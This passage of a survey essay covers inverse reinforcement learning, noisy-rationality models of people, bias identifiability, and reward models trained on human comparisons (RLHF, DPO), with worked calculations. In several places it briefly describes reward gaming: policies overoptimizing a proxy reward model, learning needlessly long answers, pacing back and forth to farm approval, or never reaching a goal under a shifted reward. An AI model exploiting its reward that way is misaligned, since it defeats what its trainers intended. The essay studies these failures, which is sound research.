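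| Her reward function stays fixed | Choice theory, as in Samuelson's shopper, and optimal control | No. Deprivation and experience change what reinforces behaviour |
| Rewards depend only on the current state and action | Optimal control | Only if the state includes her history |
| She has correct beliefs about what her actions lead to | Optimal control, which starts from known probabilities | No. Past consequences shape behaviour, even when they are a poor guide to the present |
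| The observer knows which options she has | Choice theory | In the laboratory, where the experimenter defines the operant. Shaping can also create new behaviour |
| Her errors have nothing to do with what the options are about | Choice theory and psychophysics | No. He would have looked for causes of the variation |
| She acts only for the sake of outcomes | Animal learning and choice theory | Half. He thought consequences explain behaviour, but past ones and not expected ones |

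Only the last assumption has much basis in the study of animals, and even there the model uses the consequences a planner foresees instead of those an animal has experienced.

A modeller can relax the third assumption by including more in the state, or the fifth by adding to the list of options. The fourth is harder to relax because, as Chisholm pointed out, the observer can't infer what the woman wants without assuming something about what she believes, and the simplest assumption is that her beliefs are true.

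The sixth assumption, built into the softmax rule, is that only the difference in value between the options affects how often she picks the worse one. A person who errs mainly when she is hungry, or mainly with sweet things, makes errors that depend on what she is choosing, and the observer will mistake these errors for preferences.

The seventh is less strict than it looks. If rewards can depend on actions, the observer can attach a separate reward to keeping a promise. But keeping the promise then counts as one more good to trade against pastry at some rate, and the person who made the promise may not think of it that way.

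### The case for the model

Its defenders don't need to believe all this. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agree that the relation between preferences and behaviour is far too complicated for any simple model to capture fully. They distinguish using IRL to imitate an expert, where a wrong reward function is acceptable if it makes the program behave well, from using it to find out what someone wants, where the function has to be right. The taxi results therefore support the first use more strongly than the second.

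The model is also practical to fit. In a deterministic world, the problem that Ziebart and colleagues solve has no local maxima worse than the global one, so a program that keeps improving the weights will reach the best ones. At each step it only has to compare the features in the data with those the current weights predict. A more realistic model of the driver could easily introduce such maxima.

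Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give a more general reason for optimism. Most people can learn what others intend, and machine learning has done well with vague concepts, such as what distinguishes cats from dogs, when it has enough examples. They infer that a program could learn a user's intentions accurately enough, though they call this an assumption. One weakness of the analogy is that people can label a picture of a cat with near certainty, but can't label what the woman at the bakery wants with the same certainty.

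Perhaps the best argument is that one formula can interpret many kinds of evidence. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed treating all human feedback as a noisily rational choice, even when the person doesn't think of herself as choosing. If r is her reward and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that a choice c stands for, then

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, she chooses that push over every other push she could have given, and over not pushing. When she switches the robot off, she chooses stopping over whatever it was about to do. When she compares two outputs, she chooses from a set of two, and later reward models rely on this kind of choice.

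Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes how a robot could infer a person's preferences from the state of a room. If the robot finds an unbroken vase in a room where Alice has been living, she probably cares about it, because keeping it intact took some effort. The robot would learn little from dust on the vase, because dust settles without any effort.

The weak point is that an observer can see which push a person gave but must guess which others she considered. If she could not reach the arm from the other side, her not pushing it that way is no evidence about her wishes.

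The formula can also include what the woman at the bakery says. Suppose that after each of her seven purchases she says she wishes she hadn't bought the pastry, and the observer treats each remark as a choice of not buying over buying. There are now seven choices for the pastry and ten against. If β is 1 for both purchases and remarks, d is ln(7/10), or −0.36, so the observer now infers that she would rather not have the pastry. If β is half as large for remarks as for purchases, d is about 0.09. The result depends on how much the observer trusts her remarks relative to her purchases, which the purchases and remarks alone don't determine. Both calculations treat the buying and the regret as noisy readings of one preference, so neither can represent a person whose wishes conflict.

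### Letting the person teach

The methods described so far assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But a demonstrator usually knows she is being watched, and a machine can start helping before it has finished learning. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that works for a person on a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises her by doing something clearly worse than she would have done, she demonstrates what she wanted. The agent aims to surprise her as few times as possible. Different tasks can rule out different reward functions, so a series of tasks may reveal more than repeating one task any number of times.

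Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016, the first of what researchers now call assistance games. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot should learn to satisfy her preferences without adopting them, so if she likes coffee, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than seek coffee for itself.

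Their simplest example shows why a person might act differently with a robot than she would alone. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. First she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumed she was choosing this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. So she should make one of each, which loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. The robot should expect this and read one of each as a sign that she values the two about equally. In the best joint strategy, she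 makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

In an assistance game, a person may deliberately do something slightly worse than her best to make her goal clear, whereas ordinary IRL would treat the same action as an error. People also teach each other this way. A parent tying a child's shoelace goes slowly and exaggerates each loop, and a child who inferred that slowness was the goal would have misunderstood.

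It also gives the robot a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, because it receives the payoff without knowing what the payoff is. But the robot and the person must share an understanding of how she teaches. If she makes one of each as a signal, the robot may ignore her because it thinks she is being careless. It will also learn something she never meant if it mistakes carelessness for a signal.

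Most of the assumptions in the table remain. The person still has one fixed reward function, and in the usual version of the game, she also knows it from the start. A robot that walked home with the woman could ask whether she wanted to pass the bakery, which no observer of her purchases can do, but she might not know the answer.

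## What goes wrong when people are not noisily rational, 2015 to 2026

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that can describe a woman who takes the long way home to avoid the temptation of a pastry, which the standard model can't easily do.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and his co-authors give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wants to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a noisy choice of what the smoker values may predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about those values. Their own model keeps the softmax rule but changes how the agent values its options.

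One change was hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth about 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. Thirty days later, it switches to the $100. This reversal can't happen with the usual discounting, in which each extra day shrinks every reward by the same factor.

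A sophisticated agent foresees the change of mind, unlike a naive one. Suppose a pastry gives the woman 6 units of pleasure when she buys it and 10 units of regret one step later, with k still at 1. In the shop, the pastry is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1, so she buys it. When she leaves work, two steps earlier, it is worth 6/3 − 10/4 = −0.5, so she doesn't want it. If she is naive, she expects to walk past the shop, so she takes the short way, but then buys a pastry. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would buy one, and takes the long way as long as the extra walk lowers her utility by less than 0.5. This explains both parts of her story, but she must have become sophisticated in between, and the model doesn't let an agent change type.

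The other change was to allow false beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café. It may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the short route, or it may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together.

The researchers compared the model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54 per cent) judged that the agent preferred the café, a majority so small that it could easily be chance.

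The experiments on explanations are more convincing. The researchers told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them earlier trips that suggested it liked the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the later trips. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. But the agents were only paths on a map, so the experiments don't show that the model or the people can find out what somebody really wants.

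### Three explanations of seven pastries

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer a person's biases and her reward function together, without assuming anything about either. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour the "planner", which includes all of a person's reasoning, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

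The woman bought a pastry on seven of the first ten evenings. Let d again be her reward for buying minus her reward for walking past. At least three pairs fit equally well:

| Planner | d | Chance of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option more often, with β at 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Picks the worse option more often, with β at 1 | −0.85 | 0.7 |
| Buys on seven evenings in ten out of habit, whatever the reward | 0 | 0.7 |

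Each pair gives her exact sequence of purchases a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. By Bayes' rule, observing her purchases therefore doesn't change the pairs' relative probabilities, and ten thousand evenings of observation wouldn't either. How a robot should help her depends on which pair is correct. It should offer her a pastry if she is a maximiser and keep pastries away from her if she is a minimiser. If she buys from habit, neither action makes any difference to her.

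Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. Watching the person in more environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, although it can reduce the one Ng and Russell found in the rewards of perfect agents. For example, if pastries become more expensive and the woman buys fewer, she may be a reward maximiser who dislikes paying, a reward minimiser who enjoys paying, or someone whose habit depends on the price.

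An observer who prefers the simplest explanation still can't dismiss the minimiser as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program for everything the woman does has 10,000 characters. Any pair that explains her behaviour also provides a program for it, since we can run the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much shorter than 10,000 characters. But "ignore the reward and do this" needs only a few more than those 10,000 characters, so it is about as simple as any explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner a minimiser also takes very few characters.

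This argument is sound provided the programming language is reasonable. A language designed for the purpose could represent the right pair with a single character.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is probably *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this bias for each kind of goods. This argument is a conjecture, and one could doubt it because, if the woman's brain contains something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain them too. Even then, the right pair would only tie with the degenerate ones on simplicity.

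### What could separate them

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. One might be that somebody who tries to do something and fails usually wanted to succeed.

Ordinary evidence may support some of these assumptions. An animal that reliably chose the food it valued least would probably have starved, if what it valued was at all like what it needed. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a general appeal to evolution because human goals differ from what evolution selects for. Their objection is convincing for a desire to write a novel, but less so for a liking for pastry, which is more closely tied to the need for food.

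An experiment could also rule out the simple habit that made the third pair plausible. If a bad pastry made the woman ill and she stopped buying pastries at once, as Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for pellets that had become associated with sickness, a simple habit would not explain her behaviour, though a habit with the extra rule "stop after being ill" would. The theorem would still hold after any such experiment because it allows planners of any complexity.

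Another possible approach is to examine how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think her cards give her good odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her reward for winning has opposite signs in the two cases. If we could read the decision procedure in her brain, we might see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

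We could also ask the person what she wants, but this helps only if we assume that she is more or less sincere and knows the answer, since a planner can produce words as well as actions.

### Learning how people err

An observer who already knows a person's goal in one task can learn how she errs and use this when inferring what she wants in other tasks. For example, if a chess player is trying to win, her losing moves are mistakes the observer can learn from. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. It requires a person to plan the same way across tasks, but someone who is patient at chess may be impulsive in a bakery. Shah and colleagues call this requirement a strong assumption.

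The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how the people planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward.

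| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learns the planner | Exact model of perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Noisily rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive about temptation, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 9% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

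Learning the planner gave the best average result, though not the best result for every person. Shah and colleagues thought the network's inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it, because an exact model got 98 per cent with the perfect planner. Their figures are more favourable to learning than that suggests, because the exact model did very badly with some of the noisy people and its average was well below the learned planner's.

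In a harder version, the network had no examples with known rewards. It did nearly as well, averaging 86 per cent, when the researchers first trained it to imitate a perfect planner and then let it learn the planner and the rewards together. Without the imitation step, it averaged 3 per cent.

Yet the network without the initial training was better at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, against 64 per cent for the network with the training. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a planner-reward pair can predict someone's actions very well and still be useless as a guide to what she wants. The initial training supplied the normative assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

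### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate asked how far the person's behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong. The answer depends partly on how the observer will use the reward.

Some errors are harmless. If the woman is noisily rational with β at 2 and the observer assumes that β is 1, he will infer rewards twice as large as they should be, which doesn't change how they rank her options. The shape of the noise doesn't matter either if he only wants to know the best action where he watched her, provided that she takes it more often than any other. Suppose one of three routes is 5 units better than the others, but she takes it only 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent. If the observer assumes that β is 1, he infers an advantage of ln(4/3), or 0.29. He still finds the best route, but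 if the council then adds a toll that lowers the reward of that route by 1 unit, he will wrongly advise her to take another.

A small error about how she discounts the future can be much worse. Suppose a flat gives her a reward of 90 when she moves in and −10 every month afterwards. If she discounts by 0.9 a month, the flat is worth

90 − 10(0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 90 − 90 = 0

so she is as likely to take it as not. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.95 will conclude that the flat is worth nothing either way at that rate. In fact, at 0.95 it is worth 90 − 190 = −100. If her rewards were 900 and −100, she would behave in the same way and the error would be −1,000. Even if the observer assumed 0.91, her behaviour would put no limit on the error. If he then plans for her at his own rate, he may recommend a flat that is very bad for her by that standard. An error about what she believes her actions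 will lead to can do similar damage.

Small departures also matter when someone's choices are close to random. Suppose she picks the better of two medicines 50.5 per cent of the time, but a slight tendency to reach for the left-hand shelf lowers this to 49.5 per cent. The observer then infers that she prefers the worse one. This matters little if the medicines are almost equally good, but it could be serious if they are very different and she chooses carelessly. Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to mild errors in the behavioural model.

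Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can ruin the inference. But their proof uses a person with a bizarre bias towards exactly the actions the observer recorded. For example, someone might be vastly more likely to turn the wheel by almost exactly 31.4 degrees if she has one unusual kind of reward function. The range of affected angles is so narrow that the bias hardly changes her behaviour overall, but an observer who sees her turn the wheel by 31.4 degrees should draw a completely different conclusion about her reward function than if she had no such bias.

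For less contrived people, they prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

θ* is the list of numbers that define the true reward, and θ̃ is the observer's estimate. D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities depend on the reward. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. A better model brings a lower limit on the error.

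This bound assumes that only one reward fits the data, which excludes cases like the flat. It also assumes, roughly, that if an action becomes less likely as some part of the reward grows, it doesn't become more likely again as that part grows further. Hong and colleagues find the second assumption natural in many cases, but give a navigation problem that violates it.

The sophisticated woman violates it too. Suppose taking the long way reduces her reward by 0.2. If the pleasure of a pastry is 4, she can resist it in the shop, so she takes the short way. If it is 6, she can't resist, so she takes the long way. If it is 12, she thinks the pastry is worth having even when she leaves work, so she takes the short way again. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this fairly ordinary way of dealing with temptation.

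Hong and colleagues also tested their bound on simulated people with false beliefs or short horizons, and on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad whose position the observer has to infer. Ten people played the game, and they often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the observer models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the observer's error, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and the best model was by construction the same as the behaviour it had to explain.

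### Mistakes as evidence

Irrational behaviour can even help an observer infer preferences. Suppose tea is better than coffee for somebody by 1, 2 or 3 units. A perfect maximiser always picks tea, so an observer can't tell from her choices how much better it is. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks tea 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time respectively, so the observer can tell after enough choices.

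Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to study how biases affect reward inference, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. They produced biases by changing parts of Bellman's equation. For example, a short-sighted person looks only a few steps ahead, and an optimist exaggerates the probability of good outcomes. In 20 small random environments, an observer who knew the person's bias had to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. When the observer saw 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except the one that distorted gains and losses improved the inference at some strength.

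They found the same in a driving simulator. A driver had one of four reward functions, so an observer who learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her reward, and the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged in most cases, but went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The observer's probability for the true reward then rose to about 50 per cent (geometric mean).

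This benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as noisily rational, he often did worse than if he had ignored their behaviour and kept his initial probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. The observer wrongly concludes that the distant reward isn't much better, and he becomes more confident of this with each step she takes.

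In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Recognising that someone was short-sighted also helped, even when the observer was wrong about how. But in real life the observer would first have to find out which biases a person has, and people usually have several at once.

### Similar options

A robot that learns from someone's movements has to compare the path she took with the paths she could have taken, many of which are nearly identical to one another. Softmax counts each of these as a separate option, which is the same problem as with the red and blue buses.

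In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people choose as softmax predicts by asking participants to pick a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw the same left-hand path and three similar paths on the right. Softmax gives the left-hand path odds of 0.475 to 0.525 against each path on the right, so its share should fall to about 23 per cent, but 41 per cent of the 37 participants chose it.

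Bobu and colleagues proposed a rule that divides each path's softmax weight by a measure of how many paths are similar to it. Three near-copies then count roughly as one, and the rule predicts that 47.5 per cent of people will still go left. The observed figure differed significantly from softmax's prediction but not from the new rule's, although 37 people are too few to show that the rule is accurate. The result is also evidence against Ziebart and colleagues' view that equally good paths should be equally likely.

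The new rule's advantage was less clear for inferring what people want. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug, following instructions such as keeping it away from a laptop. Since the robot can't consider every possible path, the researchers gave it different random samples of paths and checked whether it reached similar conclusions each time. This measures consistency but not accuracy, since a method can be wrong in the same way every time. In the laptop task, the new rule was more consistent than softmax with samples of up to 100 paths, and no different with larger ones. When the robot learned from all twelve people at once, softmax was more consistent.

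### Better predictors, and people who are still learning

More recent models predict people's choices much better than softmax does. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than earlier cognitive models did. An observer could use such a model to learn a lot about how people err in tasks where their goals are known. But Centaur predicts choices without separating them into a reward and a planner, and in Shah's experiment the network that predicted behaviour best was one of the worst at finding the reward.

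Other recent work drops the assumption that the person has finished learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone get better at a task. In one version, the learner's choices gradually approach noisily rational ones. In the other, she only has to be "no-regret", meaning her average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. If her total shortfall is 10 after 100 attempts and 100 after 10,000, the average has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, although she is still making mistakes.

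For each kind of learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove either that particular inference methods have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible. An observer using this approach would not have to conclude from a cat's first trial in a puzzle box that the cat liked clawing at the bars. But these theorems are about idealised learners, so they don't show how much better an observer would understand a real beginner.

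## Reward models trained on human judgements, 2006 to 2026

Researchers have also reversed the roles, so that a person watches a machine learn and rewards it by hand, much as Skinner shaped the behaviour of pigeons.

### Rewards given by hand

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, let people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot learned by Q-learning, which treats a reward as feedback on the action that has just ended. People used rewards this way, but also to show the robot what to do next, for instance by rewarding a bowl it had not yet picked up. Plain Q-learning treats such a hint as feedback too, and so reinforces whatever the robot was doing at the time. When Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to accept guidance, it learned better on several measures. In 2008 they added a separate button for encouragement, and teachers then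 used the reward less often for that purpose.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took their definition of shaping from Skinner. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead choose the action with the highest expected total reward over time. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she gives feedback. She therefore solves Minsky's credit-assignment problem herself, and TAMER can treat her feedback as a direct rating of what the agent has just done.

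Maximising total approval can also produce behaviour the trainer doesn't want. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to leave a room, and gives it +2 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step away. A robot that maximises its undiscounted total will never leave, because stepping back and forth earns +1 every two steps for as long as the session lasts. A robot using TAMER would leave, because a step towards the door always earns more than a step away.

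TAMER worked well with ordinary people as trainers. Knox and Stone asked some of them to teach a program to play Tetris "through positive and negative reinforcement". The trainers practised for ten minutes, then taught the program for about fifteen. In both tasks that Knox and Stone tried, TAMER agents reached a good level faster than programs that learned without a trainer.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they had not tested this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested a related idea by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats). Only the first two walks differed between groups. On the third, every dog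 avoided the green squares but took a detour.

People who had watched the dog walk straight through the green squares twice gave the first step of the third walk average feedback of 9.8. Those who had seen the detour twice gave the same step −18.3, and those who had seen two perfect walks gave it −10.8. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so the experiment mainly shows that people praise mediocre behaviour when it follows bad behaviour. Even so, their feedback wasn't a fixed function of the dog's position and action.

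MacGlashan and colleagues compare such feedback to an action's advantage, which is how much its value exceeds that of the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the dog always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 5 and earns praise, but once the dog has learned the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −5 and earns a scolding. An experimenter shaping a pigeon does much the same when she stops feeding it for merely turning towards the spot.

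The COACH algorithm uses the person's feedback in place of the temporal-difference error in an actor-critic program. Both measure whether things have gone better than expected, so the person does the critic's job instead of supplying the reward. This differs from the usual picture of a trainer as someone who reports the values of a reward function, as do the earlier studies of trainers who guide and encourage.

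### Choosing between two clips

In a more recent approach, people only compare examples of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and said which clip was better, that both were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these answers, and the agent learned to maximise the scores the network gave.

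The contractors usually answered in three to five seconds, and each task took half an hour to five hours of their time. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a reward function but easy to recognise.

Learning a reward model from comparisons requires an assumption about how people make them. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the softmax rule for two options, and took each clip's value to be its total reward. They described the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also gives the goal as learning a person's latent reward function, as in IRL.

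The researchers adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the model never gives a choice a probability above 95 per cent. Without this allowance, a single careless answer about two very different clips could have a large effect on the reward model. The researchers also left out every pair that a contractor couldn't compare. The contractor may have been like the woman who can't rank nursing against playing the cello, but the reward model can't learn this from the remaining data.

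### One update

To fit the model, researchers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to what people chose. For one comparison it is

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the chosen output, r_l is the score of the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability.

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.0 and answer B a score of 1.4, and an annotator prefers A. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.4), or 0.40, so the loss is 0.91. The program uses the slope of the loss to raise A's score and lower B's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If the learning rate is 0.5 and we adjust the scores directly, A rises to 1.30 and B falls to 1.10. The probability of the annotator's choice rises to 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60.

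Training a real reward model changes the network's weights instead, which also alters its scores for answers nobody has compared. The method is useful because a few thousand judgements can therefore produce scores for millions of outputs, but a judgement about one answer can also have unwanted effects on the scores of others.

### Forty people and one scorer

OpenAI applied this approach to language models in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, describes the method. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The reward model learned from every pair of answers in a ranking, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairs. The language model then learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original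 behaviour. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is strong evidence that the reward model's scores were useful for training, but it is less clear whose preferences they represented.

For most comparisons, only one contractor gave a judgement, and the reward model's input did not identify that contractor. OpenAI had also selected contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so a contractor who would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not record all three preferences.

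The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and a second group that had produced no training data agreed about 77 per cent of the time. In a similar project at Anthropic, also in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time. If all pairs of answers were equally close, 73 per cent agreement would mean that each annotator picks the more popular answer about 84 per cent of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. At 63 per cent agreement, each would pick it about three quarters of the time.

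We can't tell from these rates whether individual annotators waver or firmly disagree with one another. Thurstone saw this problem in treating a group as one judge. Asking the same annotators about the same pairs again would help to settle this, but it costs more.

### Removing the reward model

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that one can skip the separate reward model. They started from the usual aim in RLHF, which is to make the expected score high while staying close to the original language model. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best possible new model gives answer y the probability

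π(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

π_0 is the original model, r(y) is the reward for the answer, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a softmax rule again, but here it describes the machine instead of the person. Rearranging it gives

r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π_0(y)) + λ ln Z

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z terms, which are the same for all answers to one prompt, cancel. The difference then depends only on how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Suppose λ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.69, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of two thirds. Training adjusts the language model directly to raise this probability for the annotators' choices.

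"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" describes a way to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Its derivation still includes a model of the person, because it assumes that annotators choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry rule.

### An account of the judge and a signal for the machine

A reward model has to explain its judges' choices and train a machine well, and these tasks require different assumptions.

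The model can explain the choices only if each judge places all outputs on one scale and makes errors that depend only on how far apart two outputs are on it. Pooling answers from several judges also requires them to share that scale. However, comparisons avoid one weakness of IRL, because the researcher chose the two options and doesn't have to guess what else the person considered.

The scores are a good training signal if they are higher for better outputs, even if they don't explain anybody's choices. This must also hold for outputs unlike those the judges saw, because training pushes the machine towards whatever scores highest. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising,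 but the large model's rose at first and then fell.

A reward model that predicts judges' choices perfectly can still be a poor training signal. If judges tend to favour long answers even when the extra length adds nothing, a system trained on an accurate model of their choices will learn to write needlessly long answers.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the data can't distinguish a good reward signal from a bad one. Suppose an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted choices between them don't change. But the agent now gets +1 for every step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. For this reason, many researchers have made all their tasks last a fixed time.

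Leike and colleagues assume that people often find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. If so, reward modelling could train machines to do things that their users can't. The paper leaves aside whose preferences the machine should follow and how to combine different users' preferences. These questions are also part of describing the person who judges, because a reward model trained on the pooled judgements of forty people already combines their preferences in some way.

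Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick trace how these assumptions came together in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). They point out that the costs of control theory, the rewards of reinforcement learning and the preferences of economics are different kinds of thing, although RLHF uses them interchangeably. All three can be written as numbers, but that does not guarantee that one can substitute for another.

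### Do people add up rewards?

Christiano's formula assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward it contains. Knox and colleagues doubted this and proposed that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which here means a calculated shortfall and has nothing to do with the feeling. Where actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

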